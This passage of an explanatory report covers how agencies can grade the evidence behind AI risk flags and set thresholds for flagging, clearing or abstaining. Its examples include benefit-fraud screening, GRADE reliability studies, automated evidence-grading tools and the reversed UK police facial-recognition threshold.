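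ODNI also has a scale for rating finished reports against its standards. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) questions whether the scale is reliable and valid, and whether anyone should calculate an overall score from it.

### When to give no probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a rule for withholding numbers. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine the two into one of five confidence levels. They add a likelihood, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, only when they can support a probability. If scientists understand the process poorly, or if what they are assessing is ambiguous, authors report only the evidence and the agreement. If they know only the direction of a change,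 they can report that without giving its size.

The guidance was partly a response to earlier criticism. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the panel's work and found that authors had sometimes attached high confidence to statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. Under the new guidance, authors were to state precisely what they were rating and give a traceable account of their reasons.

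The confidence levels are still combined labels, so "medium confidence" can mean a lot of evidence on which experts disagree or a little evidence on which they agree. The traceable account is supposed to show which applies. Agreement can also mislead, since experts who share an assumption will agree even if it is wrong, much like the language models that gave the same wrong verdicts in Pavlíček's fact-checking tests.

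A benefits agency could apply the rule about numbers by showing no percentage on questions its caseworkers disagree about, such as what counts as a household.

### How much one finding should shift the odds

A forensic laboratory usually doesn't know the rest of the evidence in a case, so it can't say how likely a suspect is to be the culprit. It can report how far its own finding should shift the odds. The analyst states two competing explanations, such as "the DNA came from the suspect" and "the DNA came from an unrelated person", and works out how probable the finding would be under each:

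likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the first explanation is true / probability of the finding if the second is true

The claims model's flag had a likelihood ratio of 16. Many laboratories also translate the ratio into words. On the 2018 scale from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM) in the United States, anything from 2 to 99 was "limited support". In a 2015 guideline from the European network of forensic institutes, 10 to 100 was "moderate support". The flag would therefore get a different label under each, but the claim would still be only about 25% likely to be ineligible.

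Critics say that people mistake the likelihood ratio for the probability of guilt. Laboratories can reply that the report should state the number and both explanations being compared, with verbal labels only as an aid. The choice of explanations also matters, because a DNA match can be very strong evidence that a sample came from the suspect rather than a stranger, but much weaker evidence that it came from the suspect rather than the suspect's brother.

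Another criticism concerns laboratory mistakes. Suppose staff mix up samples and produce a false match once in 10,000 tests. An innocent person then has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a reported match, so the ratio can't exceed about 10,000, however rare the DNA profile is. One reply is that error rates vary between laboratories and cases, so retesting the sample is better than building an average error rate into every ratio. An agency that sometimes attaches payroll records to the wrong person has the same problem, and it should count those mistakes before it treats a payroll match as near proof.

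### How often trained graders agree

If two trained people give the same evidence different grades, a caseworker learns as much about the grader as about the evidence. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Two graders who agree on 70% of cases, when they would agree on 40% by chance, have a kappa of 0.5.

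Two tests of GRADE gave quite different impressions. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had 25 trained people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. For two raters, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group. Hartling and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers grade evidence from three medical reviews. Where they could not calculate kappa, because a reviewer had given every item the same rating, they reported the percentage of ratings that matched:

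| | Infant lung infection | Shoulder tendon tears | Hip fracture pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% matched | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% matched | 100% matched | 100% matched |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% matched | 0.18 |

Part of the gap may arise because Mustafa and colleagues' figures of 0.66 and 0.72 probably describe the average of two people's grades. They report that reliability rose to between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters and between 0.79 and 0.84 with four, as the standard formula for averaging several raters predicts. By the same formula, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.5 to 0.56, which is closer to Hartling's best result. Mustafa's raters had also just completed two training exercises.

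Later results on agreement between raters also vary. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 for GRADE ratings between one reviewer and three colleagues. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, conclude from several studies that agreement on the overall grade probably ranges from fair to substantial, partly depending on the raters' experience.

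Hartling's reviewers disagreed over questions an agency could resolve in advance. They had trouble rating precision because nobody had decided how large an effect would matter to patients. Whether pain was a direct measure depended on the question, since it was the main outcome for hip fractures but a stand-in for how well the arm worked in the shoulder review. Some reviewers thought "very low" should mean no evidence, while others used it for poor evidence.

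In Mustafa's study, reliability did not improve when pairs of raters discussed a case and submitted a joint grade. An agency that can afford two graders should therefore have them work separately and keep both grades.

### A four-level grade for an AI signal

An agency could build its own grade from five checks. Every flag starts at high and loses levels for each fault the checks find. The cut-offs below are examples, and an agency would have to set its own.

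| Check | No loss | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | The record shows the fact itself | Staff must infer the fact | Innocent people often produce the same record |
| Completeness | All the usual records are present for the right dates | One usual record is missing | The missing record could settle the case |
| Independent corroboration | Two records with separate origins fit one account | There is one record, or two with the same origin | Records with separate origins conflict |
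| Agreement on labels | Qualified staff nearly always agree on such cases | They disagree on about one case in ten | They disagree on one case in four or more |
| Validation on similar cases | Staff have investigated a few hundred similar flags | They have investigated fewer, or only in another group | They have investigated none |

The evidence behind a flag rates high if it loses no levels, moderate if it loses one, low if it loses two, and very low if it loses three or more. Even a "very low" rating means that some evidence exists. If the file never loaded, the system should report that it has no evidence to grade.

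The same record can get different grades in different places because this scheme, unlike GRADE, doesn't set a fixed starting level for each type of record. HMRC's travel data would have lost two levels for directness in Northern Ireland, where residents could easily fly out and drive home, but perhaps only one in the rest of the UK.

Suppose the software flags a claimant for undeclared wages from a warehouse. Its only evidence is a list from the staff car park's operator, showing a valid permit in her name at her address. Staff have investigated 40 such flags, all at one office, and 12 were right, so the screen shows 30%. The payroll file is late, but it arrives a week later and shows that the warehouse paid her in three of the months for which she claimed benefits.

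| Check | Permit only | Permit and payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | −1 (a permit is not a wage) | 0 |
| Completeness | −2 (payroll could settle the case) | 0 |
| Independent corroboration | −1 | 0 |
| Agreement on labels | 0 | 0 |
| Validation on similar cases | −1 | −1 (few past flags had both records) |
| Grade | Very low | Moderate |

If that payroll entry is 50 times as likely for someone with undeclared wages as for someone without, the odds rise from 30:70 to 1,500:70, and the probability rises from 30% to about 96%.

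Suppose instead that the payroll file had shown that she left the warehouse before her claim began, and that such a record was 20 times as likely for someone with no undeclared wages there as for someone with them. The probability would have dropped to about 2%. The grade would still have risen to moderate, because both records would fit the explanation that she left her job and kept her permit. A better grade means that the caseworker can rely more on the probability, whether it is high or low.

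A second record doesn't always add evidence. If a data broker's file also lists the claimant as a warehouse employee, but the broker bought its data from the car park company, the agency still has only one source, so neither the probability nor the grade should change.

The scheme counts the late payroll file against the flag twice, under completeness and under corroboration. The flag would be graded very low anyway, but in a closer case the agency might deduct only the larger of the two. Adding up levels also hides the difference between a missing record and a disputed definition, so caseworkers should be able to see the five results as well as the total.

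The agency can test the grade before relying on it. Two caseworkers can separately grade the same 100 old flags, and the agency can calculate kappa, which measures their agreement beyond chance. It can also take flags that all showed 30% and see how far one further check moved the probability. If the probability moved as much for high-graded flags as for very low-graded ones, the grade isn't measuring what it should.

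### Grading by machine

Grading every flag by hand takes time, so agencies will want software to do it. Existing tools come mostly from medicine and policy research, and many rate something easier to judge than how well the evidence supports a claim.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built Policy Atlas to help officials find research on what works. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the foundation first asked a language model to rate each document out of five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't see how the tool had reached them. A language model now reads each document's title and abstract and assigns the document to a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion. Each category has a base score, and fixed rules adjust it, for example by taking points off causal studies with small samples.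 Users can see the category and the model's explanation.

This is easier to check and dispute than a bare star rating, but it still makes mistakes. The best model chose the right category for 69 of 90 documents that people had labelled (76.7%). The category describes only the kind of study, so a careless systematic review gets the same base score as a careful one. For a group of similar policies, the tool takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if, for instance, there is only one study. Nesta lists no cap for studies that contradict each other. It also points out that a lower-ranked interview study may be what an official needs to learn how people experienced a service.

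Trip Database, a search engine for medical evidence, grades its AI-written answers by counting references. An answer scores "High" if at least 75% of its references are in the top two categories, which include official guidelines and systematic reviews. It scores "Good" at 55% to 74% and "Moderate" below that. An answer is "Limited" if the language model generated at least half of it without sources.

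An answer that cites three guidelines and one ordinary journal article scores 75%, which is "High". If the system adds another relevant ordinary article, the score drops to 60% and the grade to "Good", although the answer now has more support. Trip also acknowledges that an answer can score "High" when all its sources agree that the evidence is limited or conflicting. The score therefore measures the standing of the sources, and a doctor who took "High" to mean that a treatment probably works could be badly wrong.

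*Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of 12 tools, including an Excel macro. Most of the tools examine how researchers ran a study. Seven assess the risk of bias, mostly in randomised trials, and six need human supervision. The review compiled published results without testing any tool, and its search ended in February 2025, so it offers little evidence on newer models. A risk-of-bias rating also doesn't show whether a well-run trial is relevant to the claim it is cited to support.

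Šuster and colleagues tried to automate all of GRADE. They trained a system called EvidenceGRADEr on 13,440 grades from Cochrane, a respected series of medical reviews. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The system scored 0.78 for spotting risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for indirectness, inconsistency and unpublished results. It scored 0.5 for the overall four-level grade and 0.74 for separating the top two levels from the bottom two. It did worst on some of the faults that matter most for a fraud flag, largely because those faults were rare in its training data. Šuster and colleagues also describe an earlier scheme that was closer to a measure of prestige, since it added up points for things like the type of journal and the year of publication.

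General-purpose language models have also done poorly at assessing risk of bias. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* found only slight to fair agreement between that model and Cochrane reviewers. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had ChatGPT-o3 assess 50 trials and compared its ratings with those of their own panel and of the reviewers who had originally assessed the trials. The model rated 17 trials as high risk, the panel 11 and the original reviewers six. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.23 between the model and the panel, but only 0.36 between the panel and the original reviewers. They ran the model in spring 2025, and later models may do better, but the human reviewers agreed too little for their ratings to be a firm standard for judging those models.

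The grade a model gives when asked may not reflect what it has learned about the evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 openly available models and found that researchers could recover the strength of medical evidence from the numbers inside a model but not from the grades it stated. The study labelled truth and strength of evidence separately, so a true claim could be labelled as having weak evidence.

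A recent medical test comes closer to measuring support for a claim. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used an automated grader to judge, among other things, whether an answer matched the relevant evidence and applied it properly. On applying evidence, the grader's kappa was about 0.70, while individual physicians scored between 0.48 and 0.69. According to the paper, this does not show that the grader was better, because few answers had met the criteria for matching the evidence and the correct ruling was often ambiguous.

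The benefits agency should have software do the counting and people set the standards. A program can check whether every record has loaded, whether two records share an origin, and how many similar flags staff have investigated. Experienced staff can decide in advance how directly each type of record bears on each type of flag, which would remove one of the disagreements in Hartling's study. The program must then confirm that each record concerns the right person and the right months. Otherwise a record could count as strong evidence just because it came from payroll, and another woman's wages could raise a flag's grade from very low to moderate.

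## Setting the rule for abstaining

Once the agency has a probability and an evidence grade for each claim, it can decide when its software should give a signal. The usual starting point is a rule that Chow published in 1970. Under this rule, the agency assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and to abstaining, calculates the average penalty for each possible output for the claim, and chooses the output with the lowest average.

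### Two cut-offs from three costs

Say that wrongly flagging an eligible claimant costs 10 units, clearing an ineligible claim costs 5, and abstaining costs 1, mostly in caseworkers' time. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. If *p* is the probability that a claim is ineligible, a flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and an all-clear is wrong with probability *p*. The average costs are therefore:

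- flag: 10 × (1 − *p*)
- clear: 5 × *p*
- abstain: 1

Flagging is cheaper than abstaining when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is above 0.9. Clearing is cheaper than abstaining when 5 × *p* is less than 1, which means that *p* is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the system should abstain. The same steps work for any costs:

- flag when *p* > 1 − (abstention cost / false-positive cost)
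- clear when *p* < abstention cost / false-negative cost
- abstain in between

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version in which both mistakes have a loss of 1. If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the system flags at probabilities above 0.8 and clears at probabilities below 0.2. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general rule that covers unequal losses and more than two answers. Under this rule, the system abstains when even the best answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

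The middle band shrinks as abstaining gets more expensive:

| Abstention cost | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% |

When abstaining costs 4, the formulas give cut-offs of 0.6 for flagging and 0.8 for clearing. Flagging costs less than abstaining when *p* is above 0.6, and clearing costs less when *p* is below 0.8, so abstaining is never the best choice. At *p* = 0.7, for example, flagging costs 3 on average and clearing costs 3.5. The system only has to compare those two, and flagging costs less when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 5 × *p*, which means *p* is above 10/15, or about 0.67. At that point both cost about 3.33 on average, so the system should never abstain if abstaining costs more than that.

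Under these costs, the claims model from the first section should abstain on all 6,500 claims it would have flagged, because its typical flag is 25% likely to be right, which falls in the middle band. Flagging those claims would cost 51,000 units in total (4,900 wrong flags and 400 missed claims). Clearing every claim would cost 10,000, and abstaining on the 6,500 while clearing the rest would cost 8,500. The model is still worth having, but only to choose which claims a caseworker should examine without a score.

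The result changes if a flag does less harm. Suppose a flag leads only to a friendly phone call, and a wrong one does 0.5 units of harm. Flagging then never does more than 0.5 units of harm, while abstaining does 1, so abstaining is never worthwhile. The single cut-off drops to 0.5/5.5, about 9%, and a flag with a 25% chance of being right is now well worth giving. An agency therefore has to decide what a flag will lead to before it sets a cut-off, and reset the cut-off when that changes. HMRC's wrong matches did much less harm to families once it began giving them a month to reply before it suspended payments.

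The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, although errors matter only if they put a claim on the wrong side of a cut-off. For example, the self-employed claimants had a stated risk of 25% but a true risk of 10%, so the system would abstain on claims that it should clear. If a claim had a stated risk of 96% and a true risk of 92%, the system would flag it either way.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this fact to avoid estimating probabilities. Adapted to the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.2, their method would train two ordinary yes-or-no models. The agency trains the first to treat a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative, so it labels a claim "ineligible" only when the probability of ineligibility is above 0.9. The agency trains the second to treat a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive, so it labels a claim "eligible" only when that probability is below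 0.2. The system flags a claim if the first model labels it "ineligible", clears it if the second labels it "eligible", and otherwise abstains. The caseworker gets no percentage, which is a drawback in a review tool.

### When the evidence is weak

Chow's rule doesn't depend on how many past cases an estimate is based on. If 19 out of 20 checked flags of some kind were right, the best estimate is 95%, above the 90% cut-off, but the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 99%. If 950 out of 1,000 were right, it runs from about 93% to 96%.

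A cautious agency can require the whole interval to lie above the cut-off. It would then flag claims of the second kind and abstain on the first until staff had checked more of them. This is stricter than minimising the average loss. If the true rate for the first kind is 95%, each abstention adds half a unit of loss, because flagging would lose 0.5 and abstaining loses 1. If the true rate is 76%, each flag loses 2.4, so abstaining saves 1.4. The caution makes sense mainly because the agency will apply the same estimate to every later claim of that kind, and a few dozen more checks could correct it.

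An interval can't show that the agency has measured the wrong thing, such as stopped payments instead of ineligibility, so the agency needs a minimum evidence grade as well. Using the four-level grade from the previous section and the cut-offs of 20% and 90%, it might adopt this table:

| Plausible range of *p* | High or moderate grade | Low grade | Very low grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above 90% | Flag | Abstain and seek better evidence | Abstain and seek better evidence |
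| Partly or wholly between 20% and 90% | Abstain, and a caseworker decides unaided | Abstain and seek better evidence | Abstain and seek better evidence |
| All below 20% | Clear | Clear | Show "not assessed" and pay as normal |

Clearing a claim requires less evidence than flagging one. Because 98% of claims are eligible, requiring good evidence to clear each one would overload the agency's staff. But a claim with almost no evidence behind it should not appear on screen as "no concern found", even if the agency pays it. If a grade is low because caseworkers disagree about the definition, another record won't help, so an experienced colleague should decide.

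The warehouse claimant's case shows how the table works. Her car park permit alone was graded very low, so the system would abstain and wait for the payroll file. Once that file raises the grade to moderate, the decision depends on the probability. The original 30% came from 12 correct flags out of 40, which gives an interval of about 18% to 45%. If the payroll entry multiplies the odds by 50, the interval becomes 92% to 98%, and the system flags the claim. If it multiplies them by only 40, the lower end falls just under 90%, and the system abstains. Because this difference changes the decision, an agency that relies on such a factor needs to know how accurately it has measured it.

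### When people dispute the costs

Claimants, caseworkers and the finance ministry are unlikely to agree that a wrongful flag is exactly twice as bad as a missed one. Franc and colleagues mention that the harm from a mistake and the burden of abstaining may also come in different units, such as a patient's health and a doctor's time. An agency can avoid weighing these against each other by setting a limit on something it can count.

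*A cap on false positives* suits cases where a wrong accusation is the main worry. For example, a university might run students' essays through a detector for AI-written text. It could collect several thousand essays from before chatbots existed and set the threshold so that the detector flags no more than one in 1,000 of them. The university wouldn't need reliable examples of AI-written essays, which would be hard to collect and would go out of date with each new chatbot. But to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below one in 1,000, it would have to test about 3,000 old essays without a single false flag.

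The university has good reason to choose such a strict cap. If each essay carried the same independent risk, a student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1%, and about a 3% chance at 0.1%. The risk probably isn't independent, since a student whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's could trigger the detector repeatedly. The cap limits the average rate over all the old essays, so the university should also check the rate for groups such as students writing in a second language.

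Even with a cap on false positives, the share of flags that are right depends on how many essays are AI-written. Suppose the detector meets the 0.1% cap and catches 20% of AI-written essays. If 500 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 100 of them and about 10 human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 50 are AI-written, it flags 10 of them and still about 10 human-written ones, so about half its flags are wrong. A tutor can't check a flag against a source, as they could with plagiarism, so even a flag from a detector that meets the cap should lead only to a conversation about how the student wrote the essay.

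*A cap on selective risk* limits the error rate among the cases the system answers. Franc and colleagues define the best system under such a cap as the one that answers the most cases. They prove that, when the true probabilities are known, this system works like Chow's rule. It answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and abstains on those above it. An agency that sets a cap therefore also decides, perhaps without intending to, how much weight to give abstaining relative to an error.

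The price can be surprising. Suppose the agency sorts 100,000 claims by the chance that the system's answer will be wrong, and counts all errors equally:

| Chance of error | Claims | Expected errors | Error rate if the system answers this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 800 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 6,000 | 1,200 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,600 | 4.1% |

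With a cap of 3%, the system can answer all the claims in the first three rows and about 1,000 from the last. The claims in the last row all have the same expected loss, so the optimal system chooses among them at random. About one in four of those claimants would then get an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong, which would be hard to see in an average that includes 80,000 easy claims. The agency would be acting as if an abstention were 0.4 times as bad as an error. If it had set that figure at 0.1, the system would have answered only the first two rows.

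A program that cleared every claim would also pass the 3% cap, because only 2% of claims are ineligible. The agency can fix this by setting separate caps for the two kinds of error or by weighting the errors, which reopens the argument about how serious each kind is.

The agency also has to estimate the error rate from a sample, so it needs a margin for chance. It can choose a threshold using one set of past claims, then have staff check a fresh random sample of the claims that the system would answer at that threshold. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, it needs 99 claims with no errors, or 300 claims with no more than three errors, which is an observed rate of 1% or less. If the agency tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps whichever passes, that threshold may have passed by chance, so the agency has to use a stricter test for each threshold or draw another sample.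 The result also stops applying if the claims change.

*A limit set by reviewer capacity* is based on how many abstentions staff can handle. Franc and colleagues call the general version a bounded-coverage model, in which the system must answer at least a given share of cases and should make as few costly errors as possible on them. If caseworkers can examine 10,000 claims without help, the system abstains on the 10,000 riskiest (the last two rows of the table). The advantage is that someone will actually look at those claims.

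But staffing has nothing to do with whether a claimant is eligible. Under a capacity limit, the same claim might get an automatic flag in August, when half the office is on holiday, but go to a caseworker in September. The limit is also dangerous when something breaks. If a faulty scanner makes 30,000 claims illegible and the system can abstain on only 10,000, it has to answer 20,000 claims it can't read.

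A better way to account for capacity is to raise the cost of abstaining during a backlog, but only for all-clears. In the earlier table of cut-offs, raising that cost from 1 to 3 lowered the cut-off for a flag from 90% to 70%, so people would come under suspicion on weaker evidence because the office was busy. The agency could keep that cut-off at 90% and raise only the cut-off for clearing claims. It would then pay more ineligible claims during a backlog, which would give the finance ministry a reason to hire more caseworkers.

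### Counting the reviewer's own mistakes

So far every abstention has had the same cost, although caseworkers are better at some claims than others. In *learning to defer*, developers estimate how often the person who receives a case will get it wrong, and include those mistakes in the cost of handing it over:

cost of deferring = time + 10 × (1 − *p*) × *f* + 5 × *p* × *m*

Here *f* is the share of eligible claims that the caseworker wrongly rejects, *m* is the share of ineligible claims that she misses, and 10 and 5 are the same error costs as before. Consider two kinds of claim, each with a 30% risk of being ineligible and each taking 0.5 units of her time:

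| | Handwritten forms | Complicated business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims she wrongly rejects | 2% | 20% |
| Ineligible claims she misses | 10% | 40% |
| Cost of deferring | 0.79 | 2.50 |
| Cost of clearing | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cost of flagging | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The system should defer the handwritten form to a person and clear the business accounts itself, even though its confidence is equally low for both. Sending people every case that is hard for the software is wasteful if they find those cases even harder. The agency might do better to train one specialist in business accounts and send her those claims.

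Developers can also build the choice to abstain into the model. Charoenphakdee and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Mozannar and Sontag that adds "reject" as one more answer the model can give. Developers train the model on past cases that include both the right answer and a person's decision, so that it learns to hand over the kinds of cases people tend to get right.

Those records are hard to obtain. Many agencies know what a caseworker decided but not whether she was right. If they use her decision as the label, she will appear to make no mistakes, and the system will learn to defer far too much. Decisions she made with a score on the screen don't show how well she works without one. Her accuracy may also fall once the software takes the easy claims and leaves her only the hard ones, so the agency has to measure *f* and *m* again after the system goes live. Reviewers' reactions to being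 told that the system abstained complicate this further.

### The threshold that British police reversed

British police tried a stricter threshold for facial recognition matches and then abandoned it. They can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, and the software returns faces whose similarity score passes the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal police documents to describe what happened in 2024. In September, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the photo showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned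 a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC restored the old threshold.

Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, says the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and reversed it later that month. Either way, the stricter setting was short-lived. At the 2024 rate of around 250,000 searches a year, it would have removed the results from nearly 9,000 searches a month.

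The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the software's performance at different thresholds. The laboratory, which is the UK's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos. It ran some searches with the volunteer's own photo in the collection and some without, when any match had to be false:

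| Threshold | Right person returned when present | False match when absent | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The government and the NPCC have refused to say which threshold police use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the collection. Compared with the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

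The forces argued that they were losing leads. According to Wilding and Boffey, the NPCC accepts in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but says it significantly damaged operations. They also report forces complaining that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial Recognition Tech* quotes a statement by Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, speaking for the council, that the reversal "was made to best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

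The Home Office adds that a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigator must each compare the faces, and the investigator must look for other evidence before acting. If officers always do this, a false match wastes only a little of their time, and a low threshold makes sense for the same reason as a low cut-off for a friendly phone call.

Inspectors have since found that officers don't always corroborate matches. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight of retrospective facial recognition*, a statement from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to. Biometric Update reports that about a third of officers either wrongly thought a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence or were unsure. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants police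 to stop using the software at its current settings. Comparing the faces by eye largely repeats the software's test, as the Lipps case showed.

Critics also object to who is harmed by a false match, usually someone whose old custody photo happens to resemble the suspect. The laboratory found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search photo. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

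Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the NPCC's documents. That is some evidence for the police view. But nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match, and the inspectors could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests.

### Why 56% and 14% don't settle the argument

Both percentages count searches that returned at least one possible match, whether or not it was the right person. How many correct matches the police lost depends on how often the suspect was in the database and how well the photos showed them. Two invented sets of 100 searches both fit the published figures:

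| | Mostly false matches lost | Mostly correct matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold: right person returned | 15 | 53 |
| Old threshold: only wrong people returned | 41 | 3 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |
| Correct matches lost | 1 | 39 |

In the first set, the police gave up one correct lead to get rid of 41 false ones. In the second, they gave up 39 correct leads to get rid of three false ones, so they would be right to complain.

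The laboratory's test looks more like the first set, because even at a threshold of 0.90 the software found the right person 91.9% of the time. The real database also has about 100 times as many photos, so more strangers could resemble the suspect. But the test photos were generally good, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras. A blurred picture of the right person may score no higher than a sharp picture of a stranger. The laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for photo quality. Biometric Update, reporting on the inspection, says that successful matches fell along with false ones, but gives no numbers.

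Police could get the numbers by rerunning, at several thresholds, old searches in which fingerprints, DNA or a confession later identified the suspect. They would have to include cases in which face recognition had not helped, or the sample would favour the old setting. Many forces cannot do this now, since the inspectors found that they often lacked the information to judge what the searches contributed.

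The forces probably had more options than the two settings they argued over. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 removed over 90% of false matches and lowered the rate of correct matches only from 99.0% to 97.4%. Going up to 0.90 removed the remaining false matches but created a different inequality. The software then found the right person in 83.0% of searches for Black men and 99.0% of searches for Asian men, and a missed match matters more to the victim than to the suspect.

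Police could also have used two cut-offs. Results above the higher one would go to the investigator as usual. For a result between the two, the system would abstain from naming a candidate and report only that it had a weak resemblance on file. An investigator could open that result only after finding other evidence. Officers would keep access to some of the leads they missed, and fewer people would become suspects because of a poor photo. A result below the lower cut-off would read "no match above the threshold", since the suspect might still be in the database.

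Better software may make the dispute less important. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that a replacement from Idemia found the right person every time and made no false matches for any group, across a range of thresholds. The Home Office expected to start operational testing in early 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says the government now plans to make the software available to forces in 2027. Until then police are using the old software, and they will still need to check whether the new software's results hold for poor photos.

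### When silence is the expensive mistake

In the benefits example, a wrongful flag did more harm than a missed claim. When a missed case could mean a death, missing it does more harm than a wrongful flag. Imagine a chatbot company with 100 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning an attack. Its software catches 80 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other accounts, or about 100,000. A flagged account has about a 0.08% chance of belonging to an attacker. The company has to decide whether to tell the police, who would review its signal.

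Suppose that it assigns a loss of 10,000 to a missed attack, 10 to a wrongful referral and 1 to a check by its own staff. Referring every flagged account would lead to a total loss of about 1 million, and staying silent about all of them would lead to a loss of 800,000. Having staff read them all would lead to a loss of about 100,000, plus the losses from any mistakes the staff make. The best choice by far is therefore to abstain from referral and pass the accounts to staff, even though more than 99.9% of them are harmless. If no one were available to read the accounts, abstaining would have the same effect as staying silent.

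Suppose a staff member finds a message that names a target and a date, and attackers are 100 times as likely to write such a message as other people who get flagged. The probability that the sender is an attacker rises to about 7%. With the figures above, the company should refer the account, because the cut-off is only 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. But the figure of 10 for the harm of a wrongful referral may be far too low. Armed officers might arrive at the home of someone writing a crime novel, and people with violent thoughts might stop asking for help if they expect the company to report them. If that figure is raised to 1,000, the cut-off rises to about 9% and the company should not refer the account.

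If the company refers only accounts where an attack is more likely than not, it is treating a wrongful referral as at least as harmful as a missed attack. Few people would defend that weighting if the police response were a visit from a mental health worker. The company can lower the right cut-off by agreeing with police on a gentler first response. It should also decide how harmful it considers each error before anything goes wrong, because a missed attack will be in the news, while most people harmed by a wrongful referral will never be counted.

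## Showing grades and abstentions to reviewers

To estimate the expected loss from deferring a case, developers usually apply the error rates of people who worked without AI. The *f* and *m* in the formula for learning to defer are rates of this kind. Developers who do this assume that a caseworker who reads "the system abstains" treats the claim as she would if the agency had no system. But she might work harder because she takes the notice to mean that the claim is difficult, or take less care because she thinks the software would have flagged any real problem.

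### What clinicians did when the model deferred

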